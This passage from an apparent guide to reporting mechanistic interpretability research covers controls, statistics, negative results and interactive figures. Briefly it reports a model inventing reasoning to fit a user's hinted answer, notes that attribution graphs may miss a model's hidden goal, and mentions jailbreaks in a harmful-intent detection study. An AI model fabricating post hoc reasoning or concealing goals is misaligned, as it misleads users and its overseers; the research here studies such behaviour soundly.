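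Her random directions have a subtler problem. Ablating one of them lowered the model's score by only a point or two, compared with 22 points for the sentiment direction. But most of the model's activity may lie along a few directions, in which case ablating a random one removes very little activity and so does little harm. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports this kind of mismatch in three language models. In one group of experiments, every control changed the models' activity by less than half as much as the real edit did, which might explain why the controls had almost no effect. The paper concludes that even a random direction with matched geometry is not enough, and relies mainly on a control with shuffled labels.

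The student can copy this by assigning random labels to her 400 reviews, training a probe on them, and ablating the direction it finds. If she does this a hundred times and reports how much activity each ablation removed, readers can judge whether the comparison is fair.

Passing a control doesn't establish that an interpretation is correct. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests this with SAEs trained on two small Pythia models. The researchers named each feature after the next token that was most over-represented when the feature was active, and accepted the name if the token was more than four times as common as usual. This rule rejected all 16 meaningless features they constructed. They then ablated the features with the strongest associations, one at a time, on text that hadn't been used for naming. If a feature helped predict its token, ablating it should have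 harmed predictions of that token more than other predictions. This happened for 45% of the features they could evaluate, compared with 0.5% of matched controls.

The names were therefore informative, but more than half of them failed the causal test. Some of those may still be correct, since other parts of the model may have compensated.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as failing a check. Makelov and colleagues reported that patching could produce convincing but illusory results. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that reasonable explanations could also meet the Makelov team's definition of an illusion. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated its method. An author whose result fails a check should report the failure, but may argue that the check was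 flawed.

### How strict should the statistics be?

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there is no real effect. Many fields accept anything below 0.05. Nanda thinks this is too lenient and that exploratory researchers should be sceptical of any p-value above 0.001, because there are so many hypotheses they might have tried.

He cites 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings, in which 74% of the findings originally reported at *p* ≤ 0.005 replicated, compared with only 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. These rates may not hold for interpretability, since it is a different field and Nanda acknowledges that tests of this kind are fairly rare in machine learning. But the reason for using a strict threshold still applies. If each of the student's 140 plots had tested a separate effect that didn't exist, about seven would have passed at 0.05 by chance,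 and probably none would have passed at 0.001.

Readers can make this adjustment only if they know how many hypotheses the author tested. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) is unusually open about this. Its researchers tested 141 hypotheses about models trained on biological data. About 40 had at least weakly positive results, roughly 27 of those survived the main control, and fewer than 15 survived the strictest one. If the paper had presented only those last hypotheses, it would have looked much like the work of a team that had tested nothing else and been right every time.

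To get a p-value below a strict threshold such as 0.001 with the formula from Méloux and colleagues, the student would need at least 1,000 untrained copies. That is feasible for a simple probe on a small model, but it may not be for a large one. If she can run only 100 copies, she could report that number and the highest score among them. If none exceeds 71%, most readers will find that more persuasive than the p-value.

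P-values also do little to support her headline claim that an effect is nearly absent. Ablating the direction lowered accuracy on sarcastic reviews from 81% to 80%, or from 243 correct answers out of 300 to 240. Suppose the model got 12 reviews wrong that it had previously got right, and 9 right that it had previously got wrong. The estimated loss is then 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 4. She can't conclude from this that the direction has no effect on sarcastic reviews, but any loss of accuracy is probably much smaller than the 22 points on plain ones, which is enough to support her claim. If she had tested 30 sarcastic reviews instead of 300, the interval would have been about three times as wide and her claim much weaker.

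This interval covers only the chance variation in which reviews she collected. Her result could also depend on how she worded the question to the model, how she divided the reviews between training and testing, or which random seed she used. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* recommends running activation patching on several sets of prompts and reporting how much the outcome changes. The student could word her question in five ways (such as "Did the reviewer like this film?" and "Is this review positive or negative?") and give the range of results. If the drop on plain reviews ranges from 19 to 24 points, she can report that in one sentence, but if it ranges from 4 to 30, she needs to find out why before she publishes.

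### What came before the results, and what came after

*Post hoc analysis*, or interpreting results after seeing them, is a normal part of research. But a prediction that comes true is more impressive, because the researcher couldn't adjust it to fit the results. Nanda asks authors to track which results they had before formulating a claim and which they obtained afterwards.

The student predicted some of her findings and explained others afterwards. She guessed in her first week that sentiment would lie along one direction in the middle layers, so the ablation tested a prediction. She did not expect the bright patch on the full stop, and her explanation of it is post hoc. The sarcasm result also began as a surprise. She noticed that the probe had failed on a few of her original 400 reviews, hypothesized that it was reading tone literally, and collected 300 new reviews to find out. The test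 on the new reviews therefore checks a prediction, as long as she leaves the original few out of the 300. She might write, "We noticed this failure in our first dataset and formed the hypothesis then. We tested it once, on reviews we collected afterwards."

It helps to write down the prediction and the rule for deciding whether it succeeded, and to date them. *Phantom Evidence* recommends fixing such criteria before seeing any outputs. If the student decides what counts as gloomy only after reading the continuations, she can count many borderline cases in favor of her prediction without noticing.

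A correct prediction can still rest on a wrong explanation. Nanda worked out his algorithm for group operations before his team had its main evidence, but other researchers later replaced it with a different account. According to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, a third study found that both accounts were partly right and that differences in experimental method had made them impossible to compare.

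### What to release

Readers can check very little of this from the paper alone. Nanda suggests that authors upload their code and, if they have time, make sure it runs on a fresh machine, write a README with links to the model weights and data, and provide a notebook that demonstrates the key parts.

The fresh machine matters because code often depends on a file or setting that exists only on the author's computer. The student can test for this by asking her labmate to download everything and reproduce one number. Her notebook should load the model, ablate the direction, and print the accuracy on plain and sarcastic reviews before and after. It should be short enough to read in a few minutes. A stranger who followed it might have caught the bug that shifted her patches by one token. (Language models can now do some of this re-running.)

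She should also release the data behind her examples: all 120 continuations with her labmate's labels, the 300 sarcastic reviews, and the random seed she used to draw sentences for her table. A sceptic can then draw another twenty sentences. Méloux and colleagues would also like researchers to share the model activity they recorded, so that others can try a different analysis without repeating the experiment.

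### Does this stifle exploration?

A hundred untrained copies and a blinded labmate are a lot to ask of someone who has just noticed something odd in a model, and if every observation required them, people would publish fewer observations. Some advocates of stricter standards accept this. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses, and *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* grants that a new field benefits from starting out free-form and flexible.

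Nanda also makes an exception for existence proofs, where one trustworthy example is enough even if the author searched for it. He accepts reading a few examples by hand when this is strong evidence for a claim, but says the author should state that it is and explain why.

The student's review "Dreadful. I have only seen it four times." would qualify, because it proves that the probe and the model can disagree. She could post it online the same afternoon, without a baseline, and other people might find it useful.

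The example still has to be trustworthy. In a few hundred reviews the model will sometimes give the right answer by luck, so she should check that it still answers correctly when she rewords the question or changes "four" to "five". She also has to claim only what one example can support. Bolukbasi and colleagues' three sentences about songs proved that neuron 221 responds strongly to some questions about songs, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that this is the neuron's function.

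## How should limitations, failed hypotheses and negative results be reported?

The student's draft still leaves out several things she knows. All 300 of her sarcastic reviews are blunt, with words that express the opposite of the reviewer's opinion. She once believed a particular attention head carried sentiment to the full stop, but dropped the idea when ablating the head changed nothing. She also searched an SAE for a sentiment feature and didn't find one.

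Readers need different information about limitations, failed hypotheses and negative results, though many authors would put all three in one paragraph called "Limitations". A limitation narrows a claim that still stands. A failed hypothesis is an explanation that the author tested and gave up, and reporting it may save someone else from testing it again. A method's failure is a finding too, and needs evidence like any other.

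### Vague and specific statements

The student could describe each of the three badly or well. (The SAE's score is invented, like her other numbers.)

| What she is reporting | Vague | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on her headline | "Our results may not generalise to other data." | "Read literally, each of our sarcastic reviews means the opposite of what its writer intended. The probe would probably score above 30% on milder irony, which we did not test." |
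| A dropped hypothesis | "We explored other mechanisms without success." | "We predicted that ablating one attention head would lower accuracy on plain reviews. It stayed at 90%. We ablated only this head, so another may have taken over." |
| A method that failed | "SAEs were not useful here." | "The best single SAE feature classified 74% of plain reviews correctly, against 92% for the probe. We used a published SAE and did not retrain it on reviews." |

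The vague limitation applies to every machine learning paper, so readers learn nothing from it. The specific one identifies which number is affected and in which direction it is probably off, so a reader who wants to use the probe on milder irony knows not to rely on the 30% figure.

A report of a dropped hypothesis should include the prediction, the test, the result, and whether the test could have missed a real effect. For example, a student who removes an attention head and sees no change in the model's performance has shown that the model can do without the head, but the head may still do something when it is present.

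For a failed method, readers mostly want to know what the author compared it with and how hard she tried to make it work.

Nanda argues in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* that authors owe readers a good-faith effort to report limitations, because authors know far more about the work than readers do.

### Two explanations of the same network

An author can also publish a failed hypothesis without knowing it has failed, as happened with small networks trained on *group operations*. A mathematical group is a set of operations that one can carry out one after another and undo. The clock-face addition in the grokking paper is one example. Another is the 120 ways of rearranging five cards, since one shuffle followed by another always equals a single shuffle from the same 120. The network receives two shuffles and must output the combined one.

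Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks do this by multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(*a*) to each shuffle *a* so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. Such an assignment is called a *representation*. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Turn the two input shuffles into matrices, ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
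2. Multiply them to get ρ(*ab*).
3. For each possible answer *c*, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes *c*, and add up the numbers on the diagonal (the *trace*).

The score of an answer is therefore

tr(ρ(*ab*) ρ(*c*⁻¹))

If *c* is correct, undoing it leaves the "do nothing" matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For the network's main representation, the score is the number of cards that *c* puts in the right place, minus one, so the right answer scores 4 and an answer with two cards swapped scores 2. The trigonometric algorithm from the grokking paper is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

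Chughtai and colleagues gave four lines of evidence, much like those in the grokking paper:

- Two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs. One was the card-counting representation, and the other records only whether a shuffle is odd or even.
- The weights that read in the shuffles used 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly as many as these two representations need.
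- The researchers could extract the matrices ρ(*ab*) from the activity of the neurons.
- Ablating the parts that the algorithm needs destroyed the network's performance, while ablating the rest did no harm and often helped.

Nanda recalls that he had worked out the algorithm before the team had its key evidence, and that he "felt very confident".

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and came to a different conclusion. In their account, a typical neuron checks where one card ends up. For example, one neuron might check whether the card that starts in position 5 finishes in position 1. The first shuffle sends this card to a position from 1 to 5, which contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 respectively. The second shuffle brings a card to position 1 from one of the same five positions, which contributes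 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. If the two positions match, the card finishes in position 1 and the numbers cancel. Otherwise the sum is not zero and the neuron may fire. Firing therefore indicates that the card finished somewhere else. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of positions, are enough to identify any shuffle without multiplying matrices.

Mathematicians call a set of shuffles that share this kind of property a *coset*. Stander and colleagues found that, in 228 networks, over 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than over all shuffles. Most hardly varied within those cosets at all.

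They also tested a prediction that the coset account makes and the matrix account does not. The neurons in these networks output zero whenever their sum is negative, so the neuron above misses half of the mismatches. If the coset account is right, a neuron that ignored the sign of its sum would be a better detector, and making that change after training should improve the network. When they did, the network's loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth.

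The first paper's evidence had looked good partly because much of it fits both accounts. A network that counts the cosets shared by *ab* and *c* is counting the cards on which they agree, so it produces the same pattern of scores as one that multiplies matrices. The ablation results also fit both accounts. Stander and colleagues could not replicate the other two lines of evidence, except for the simple odd-or-even representation.

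### How the dispute came out

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly. Each neuron draws on a single representation and is nearly constant on cosets. But neither team had explained how the neurons work together. The first had treated the step in which neurons multiply matrices as a black box, and the second had given a description that fits many choices of weights, including some that would not work.

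Both had missed a small set of points that the matrices move onto one another. For the card-counting representation, these are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and each matrix rearranges the points just as the shuffle rearranges the cards. The network has at least one neuron for every pair of points, so at least 25. This neuron count also explained a puzzle from the first paper, which was why networks learned this representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size. The other requires at least ten points, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

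Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by writing programs that take a network and an explanation of it and return an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. Someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee a certain accuracy with less work than trying every input, because the explanation shows which inputs the network treats alike. For 45% of the 100 networks they trained, their own explanation gave a guarantee of at least 95%, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. The coset explanation never gave a guarantee above 0%.

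They claimed to understand only about half of their networks, and for many of the others they identified how the network departed from their explanation. They also warned that the 0% is not strong evidence against the coset account, because they might have been too pessimistic when turning it into a program. But when they repeated the causal experiments by Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account could not describe, the results went in the same direction as the original ones. So although those experiments could have refuted the coset account, their results support it less than they had seemed to.

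Calling the first paper "replaced" overstates how much of it the field has dropped. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that every neuron in a simplified network settles on a single representation with probability one. These neurons square their input instead of setting negative values to zero, so the proof doesn't exactly cover the original networks, but it supports one of Chughtai and colleagues' main observations.

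The first two teams both used the word "completely" to describe their understanding. Their observations of single neurons have held up better than their accounts of the whole computation, and a paper that separates the two is easier to correct later. Wu and colleagues claimed the least, and theirs is the paper that lets readers tell where the explanation stops working.

Nanda concludes that even a complex prediction can come true for the wrong reason. In this case, several predictions came true because a rival explanation implied them too. So an author who reports that she predicted a result in advance should also say whether the best alternative explanation would have predicted it, as the student did when she compared her probe with a word count.

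The people involved behaved well. Chughtai discussed the project with the second team while it was under way, and Nanda told them to "not hold back for fear of offending" him. They didn't, and their abstract describes the earlier paper as one that "alleges to find a different algorithm". Nanda's own advice on criticising earlier work is a little gentler. He wants authors to explain clearly what was flawed and why it matters, without criticising the people or their motives.

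The student can show that her two models judge sarcastic reviews almost as well without the sentiment direction, but she doesn't know what they use instead. This gap limits her main claim more than anything in the table, and she can admit it in one sentence.

### Saying how often the method works

A set of correct case studies can still mislead, because readers may assume that the method usually works that well. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used attribution graphs, diagrams that trace the steps from a prompt to an answer, to describe how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku handles tasks such as rhyming, arithmetic and refusing harmful requests.

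Before its first case study, "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It describes its examples as success cases and "a biased sample", and says that even in these the researchers captured only a small fraction of what the model does. It also says that the graphs describe a more interpretable stand-in for the model, which copies it imperfectly, and that the researchers simplified the graphs further using their own judgement.

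The success rate of a quarter is a rough figure. The researchers chose the prompts, decided what counted as satisfying, and said the rate was hard to quantify, so another team could easily arrive at a different one. But reporting it is far more useful than saying only that the method has limitations, because readers who plan to use attribution graphs will expect most attempts to fail.

The researchers also report the case studies' own limitations alongside the results they affect. In the best-known example, the model completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, choosing its rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Instead they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the second line began. They reported the abandoned hypothesis in a single sentence.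 This helps readers judge the result, because people who expected improvisation are less likely to have read planning into the evidence. They added that they found such features in only about half of the poems they studied, and that they didn't know whether their tool had missed them in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan.

Lindsey and colleagues studied why a model declines to say which sport an unknown "Michael Batkin" plays. They found features for unfamiliar names that seemed to help cause this. If they did, activating them in a question about Michael Jordan should have made the model decline that question too, but it didn't. The experiments that did work needed changes much larger than the features' normal activity. The researchers reported both the failure and the size of these changes, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

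Lindsey and colleagues also wrote that if someone used attribution graphs to check a model for a hidden goal and found no problem, this should reduce their suspicion only very modestly. The method could well have missed it. Reporting this limitation is especially useful because it helps users decide how much weight to give a clean result.

The researchers are also specific about what they couldn't explain. In one example, the model works backwards from an answer the user hinted at and invents reasoning to fit. They could trace this reasoning but couldn't explain why the model paid attention to the hint, because their method doesn't show how attention patterns form.

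### Reporting that a method failed

In the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), on which it had spent much of its effort. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to know whether SAEs could do anything useful that simpler tools could not. They tested this on the task of detecting harmful intent in users' messages to a chat model.

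The team trained classifiers on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, some with *jailbreaks* (tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests) that had not appeared in training. Before they started, the researchers predicted that a classifier using only a few SAE features would handle unfamiliar examples better than an ordinary linear probe, because it would pick up the concepts that matter and ignore accidental patterns in the training data.

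The opposite happened. The probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples, where 1 means it always ranks a harmful message above a harmless one and 0.5 is guessing. The best single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. With around twenty features, the SAE classifier did very well on familiar data but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set.

This is a good report of a failure because the team tested an obvious explanation for it and looked for where information was being lost. Their SAEs had been trained on ordinary text rather than chat conversations, so they retrained them on chat data, which closed only about half of the gap to the probe. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity. Its score on unfamiliar examples fell by 0.048, or 0.039 with a retrained SAE, but hardly changed on familiar data. The SAE was therefore discarding information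 that the probe needed for unfamiliar examples.

The researchers then listed possible explanations, but could not tell which were right. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might fail. Current SAEs may learn the right concepts badly or miss some of them, problems that better training might fix. The SAE may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as the real signal. Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these explanations were true at once. They also admitted that they were no longer sure their original prediction was well founded, even for an ideal SAE.

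The paper reports one success for the SAE. A feature for question marks separated the harmless messages from the harmful ones very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The linear probe would probably have learned the same shortcut, so the researchers cleaned the data to remove it. The paper says this made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, since the probe benefited from a flaw found using the SAE.

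Smith and colleagues wrote that no single negative result should change anyone's mind very much, because the task might suit SAEs badly. They announced that they would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority because there were many similar failures elsewhere and clear successes were hard to find. They speculated that the field had invested too much in this research, but they did not conclude that SAEs are useless. By December, as Nanda explained in his talk on the team's change of direction, they had settled on using SAEs more narrowly, to suggest hypotheses that nobody had thought of.

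Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also concluded that SAEs had clear shortcomings for probing. They found that simple methods could uncover accidental patterns in a dataset too, which weakens even the one success. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that their results were "now substantially more negative" than in a post from a few months before. Their study is not independent of Smith and colleagues' work, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. But a parallel study by Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for SAEs at detecting misuse of biology, and Smith and colleagues discussed it alongside their own results.

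The student's SAE result rests on much less evidence than this. She tried one published SAE on one task and never retrained it. She can report the 74% in her appendix, but she shouldn't use it to draw conclusions about SAEs in general.

### What the author learned the hard way

Researchers also learn which settings fail, which plots look convincing even when the code is broken, and what they got wrong for months. Nanda calls this tacit knowledge and thinks it is often the most valuable product of a project. Papers rarely include it because their standard structure favors statements that an author can defend rigorously, which is hard to do for much of this knowledge.

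He suggests putting this material in the first appendix or a companion blog post, and says that the author can write more freely in either. He would include mistakes, tips for replication, signs that an experiment had gone wrong, common misreadings of the results, and the author's hunches about the bigger picture.

The student might write:

"For a week our patches were off by one token, but the heat map looked sensible. We caught the error by checking the effect of patching before the first layer. If two reviews differ in one word, a patch there can only have an effect at that word, but ours had its effect at the full stop."

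"For two months we assumed that the model misread sarcastic reviews, because the probe did. Asking the model took ten minutes."

"When steering, start with a low strength. If the text turns to gibberish, you have gone much too far."

All of this would be cut from the main text, and a reviewer would probably skip it. But the first paragraph could save another student a week, because the check works for any patching experiment on matched sentences. The second could keep someone from mistaking a probe's errors for the model's.

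Hunches are riskier. Nanda wants authors to share what they believe after several months in an area, even if they can't fully defend it, but he had also felt sure about how networks combine shuffles. Readers should treat such a hunch as a suggestion for an experiment. It helps if the author labels it as a hunch and keeps it separate from the results.

Negative results that are too small for a paper can go in a progress update. Google DeepMind's team used one to collect replications, negative results and small investigations that did not meet its bar for a paper. Smith and colleagues later used the same format for their SAE results.

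### Does candour pay?

Nanda thinks authors often make the mistake of trying to sound as exciting as possible. He argues that the competent researchers whose opinion matters most will see through it, and he thinks much better of a paper that is open about its limitations from the start. But he isn't sure whether such openness makes a paper easier or harder to publish.

Bau Lab goes further and tells students that scrupulous honesty is in their short-term interest as well as their long-term one. The long-term argument is easy to accept, because a researcher known to be reliable will find it easier to persuade people next time. The short-term argument is harder to accept, because a limitations paragraph could point reviewers to a reason to reject the paper. The course itself warns that reviewers often reject a "puppy with six toes", its term for an exciting paper with one obvious flaw.

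Whether that matters depends on what the reviewer would otherwise have noticed. If a careful reviewer would spot the problem anyway, the author loses nothing by raising it first and can say how large it is. A reviewer of the student's paper, for example, will surely ask what kinds of sarcasm she tested. If the reviewer would never have noticed, hiding the problem may well help the paper get accepted, but it harms the reader. So the case for candour is partly ethical, and it seems better to admit this than to promise students that honesty will always help them.

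Published papers show only that a candid paper can be accepted. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted the largely negative study by Kantamneni and colleagues. It had also published the paper by Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and accepted the rival account the following year. We can't tell from these cases how many similar papers were rejected. Authors can't learn much from their own records either, because peer review is noisy. Nanda points to a 2021 experiment in which the NeurIPS conference gave some papers to two separate sets of reviewers, and he considers the results poor. A fair test of candour would give two groups of reviewers the same paper, with the limitations stated in only one copy.

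Reporting limitations and negative results is also riskier for some researchers than for others. Nanda admits that he is in a fortunate position. Lindsey and colleagues published on Anthropic's own site, so they did not need a conference to accept their estimate of one in four, whereas a student may need her paper to finish her degree.

She can at least avoid making her limitations look worse than they are. Bau's course warns against closing with a list of future work, which reads as a list of things the authors ran out of time for. "Future work should test milder irony, larger models and other languages" sounds like an apology and leaves the reader unsure how each gap affects the claim. Both Nanda and Bau's course accept a brief mention of a promising direction in the discussion, and Nanda suggests that a fuller plan can go with the tacit knowledge in an appendix or blog post. The student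 should move her list to the appendix and keep the sentence about blunt reviews in the discussion, with its estimate of whether the 30% is too high or too low. Or she could collect fifty mildly ironic reviews this week and replace that sentence with a measured figure.

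## What do figures add, and when is an interactive one worth making?

The student can put as many plots as she likes in the appendix, but the main text of her paper has room for about four. Many readers will look at those four right after the abstract, and some will struggle to understand them.

The sentence "Accuracy fell from 90% to 68%" gives a reader one comparison. A graph of the same experiment can also show how much the result varied and what happened in the control. Readers can check the author's description against the graph.

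### Static figures

In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda tells authors to decide what a reader should take away from a figure before choosing a kind of plot. He warns against just putting whatever numbers the experiment produced into standard plotting software. The student's main experiment produced four accuracies for each of two models, which a standard bar chart would show as eight bars. But she wants readers to notice the drop in accuracy within each pair of bars, which is large for plain reviews and tiny for sarcastic ones. If she draws each pair as two dots joined by a line, readers will see one steep line and one nearly flat one.

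Nanda also likes an explanatory diagram as the first figure, one that would catch people's eye at the top of a social media thread about the paper. He considers the diagram in the grokking paper critical to explaining its algorithm. Some good first figures combine several key graphs instead. The student can put a diagram and a graph side by side. The left half would show her two example reviews, with mistakes in bold:

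| Review | Probe's reading | Model's answer | Model's answer without the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dreadful. I walked out after ten minutes." | Disliked it | Disliked it | **Liked it** |
| "Dreadful. I have only seen it four times." | **Disliked it** | Liked it | Liked it |

The right half would show the steep line and the flat one. Her caption might read:

"**Figure 1.** Two language models classify sarcastic film reviews almost as accurately without their sentiment direction. *Left:* the probe classifies the sarcastic review by its literal meaning, but the model classifies it correctly, even after we remove the direction. We chose these two reviews for their clarity. *Right:* accuracy before and after we remove the direction, on plain reviews and on 300 sarcastic ones. Dark lines show the first model and pale lines show the second. Bars show 95% confidence intervals, and the dashed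 line at 50% marks chance accuracy. Removing a random direction lowers accuracy on plain reviews by only one or two percentage points."

That is long for a caption, but Nanda wants captions to give the context, the intended interpretation and the key technical details. Ideally, a reader would need only the figure and its caption, though he admits this is ambitious.

Both lines in the right half have to share an axis, which could run from 50% to 100%. If the student gave the sarcastic reviews their own axis from 79% to 82%, a one-point drop would look nearly as steep as the 22-point drop beside it.

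Colours can mislead in the same way. Suppose each cell of her patching heat map shows the share of the original answer that a patch restored, and the values run from −0.1, where the patch pushed the answer slightly the wrong way, to 0.7. Many plotting programs stretch a red-white-blue scale over the data's range, which puts white at 0.3. Every cell where the patch did nothing then comes out pink, as if the patch had pushed the answer the wrong way. Nanda's rule is that zero should be white. The scale for data without negative values should run from white to one dark colour. He also advises against relying on red and green to convey anything important, because about 4% of people are red-green colour-blind.

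In a graph with many lines, he suggests making the important one dark and the others pale. If the student trains probes on a hundred untrained copies of her model as a control, she can draw the real model's probe accuracy at each layer as a dark line over a hundred pale grey ones, so readers can compare them at a glance.

### What Distill started

A static figure contains only what its author chose to include, which is a weakness when much of the evidence is examples. An *interactive figure* is one on a web page that readers can query or change, for example by hovering, selecting or entering their own input.

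Distill, the journal that Olah and Carter helped edit until it stopped publishing in 2021, specialised in interactive figures. Readers of a typical article might drag a slider to change a simulation, or click a symbol in an equation to see what it stands for. Distill also ran the original Circuits thread, a series of interpretability articles, from March 2020 to April 2021. Anthropic continued the series in December 2021 as the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, and released PySvelte, a tool for connecting Python, which most researchers use to run their experiments, to interactive diagrams on the web. Olah and Carter co-wrote both of the Anthropic papers whose interfaces are described next.

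### Browsing features

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) argue that the features an SAE finds are much easier to interpret than a model's neurons. They trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer and focused on one SAE with 4,096 features. The four features they examine in detail respond to Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing computer data as text). They write that they cherry-picked these four for being easy to analyse.

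A sceptic will therefore want to know about the other 4,092, and can look them up in a *feature browser*, a set of web pages with one entry per feature. A reader might use it like this:

1. **Pick a feature.** The reader can sort the list at random and take whatever comes up. This deals with the suspicion that only the best features look meaningful.
2. **Read examples at several strengths.** The entry shows text that activates the feature strongly, moderately and weakly, so the reader can see whether a label that fits the top examples still fits further down. Of the tokens that activate the Arabic feature strongly, 98% are in Arabic script, compared with 25% of those that barely activate it. (Only 0.13% of the training text is Arabic, so even 25% is a lot.)
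3. **See which next tokens the feature promotes.** If an "Arabic" feature made French words more likely, something would be wrong with the label.
4. **Check the ablations.** A blue underline marks a token that becomes less likely when the researchers ablate the feature, and a red one marks a token that becomes more likely. The reader can use these to judge whether the model relies on the feature or the SAE has merely found a pattern in the text.
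5. **Switch to whole texts.** A separate view covers 25 texts and lists every feature active on each token. The Arabic feature often fails to respond to "al-", the Arabic word for "the". A display like this shows that another Arabic feature responds there instead.

The examples at several activation strengths address the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found with neuron 221, whose top examples suggested a different meaning in each dataset. Bricken and colleagues say that many neurons with several meanings seem to have only one until someone reads the weaker examples.

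Adam Jermyn, a co-author, also rated 412 sets of examples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. However, Jermyn had a stake in the result, and the team had excluded 460 features that were never or almost never active. The browser is useful here because readers can repeat the exercise themselves. Bricken and colleagues suggest sorting the features at random to do this.

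Readers can also browse features from a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Many of these features respond to a single word, such as "span" or "nature", and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. Readers who know the later work on SAEs and untrained models will find this comparison more useful than the average scores.

A browser can't establish that an SAE has found the model's own features, and it is no better than a static list for a reader who looks at only the top few examples. Readers who scroll down will find that the labels fit less well at weak activations, as the paper acknowledges.

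### Following an attribution graph

A feature browser shows one feature at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to show how features work together. Lindsey's team also used these diagrams to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers first build a stand-in for the model, with interpretable features in place of its ordinary neurons. They run one prompt through it and draw a node for every active feature. An arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* has the weight

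*A* = *a* × *w*

where *a* is how active *s* is and *w* is how strongly *s* connects to *t*. The researchers hold the model's attention patterns fixed, so the arrows into *t* add up exactly to the input *t* receives. If *t* has an input of 5 and one arrow contributes 4, the reader knows where most of it came from.

One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which a small 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Software removes the least influential ones, which typically leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, still far too many for a printed figure. In the interactive version, a reader can work backwards:

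1. Start at the output, "DAG", and look at which nodes feed into it. Some of these features promote "DAG" itself.
2. Follow the arrows back through features that promote "DA" at the start of a word, then through features for single initial letters, to the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group".
3. Open a feature along the way and read the examples that activate it, to see whether its label is fair.
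4. Select several nodes and group them. Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, and since only its initial letter matters here, the reader can treat them as one.
5. Compare the result with the simplified diagram in the paper, which has a box for each group.

An interactive figure lets readers check whether researchers got a tidy diagram by grouping and omitting nodes to suit their story. Ameisen and colleagues grouped nodes by hand because no automatic method produced groupings good enough for their purposes. They did not try to measure how coherent the groups were, and left readers to verify this. They also did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams often omit parts that are necessary but dull, such as features that recognise a maths problem.

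Pruning a graph can leave out a lot even before anyone draws a simplified diagram of it. For another acronym, Ameisen and colleagues published the same graph with four degrees of pruning. The largest version had 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, which roughly means that it accounted for 87% of the input to the nodes that matter. The default version had 55 nodes and scored 0.70, and the smallest had 27 and scored 0.58. An author who prunes a graph to fit on a page can report a score like this beside the figure.

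A reader can't learn from the graph whether the real model works this way, because the graph describes the stand-in. On its own, the largest stand-in for the 18-layer model picked the same next token as the real model on only half of the test prompts. The researchers correct the stand-in for each prompt they study so that its output matches the real model's, but it could still compute that output differently. They have to intervene on the real model to find out.

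One such test used the sum 36 + 59, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers with 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. That result would make an appealing figure. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, where the same logic predicts 92, and they told readers to be skeptical of such numerology.

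Lindsey and colleagues put a simplified static diagram at the centre of most of their case studies, with the interactive graph beside it, so that readers who never open the interface can still follow the findings. They warn that the interface is fairly complex and takes time to learn, and say that it isn't needed to read the paper. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the static diagram has one path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin" and another from "capital" through "say a capital". A casual reader can follow it in half a minute.

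### The same arrangement in 2026

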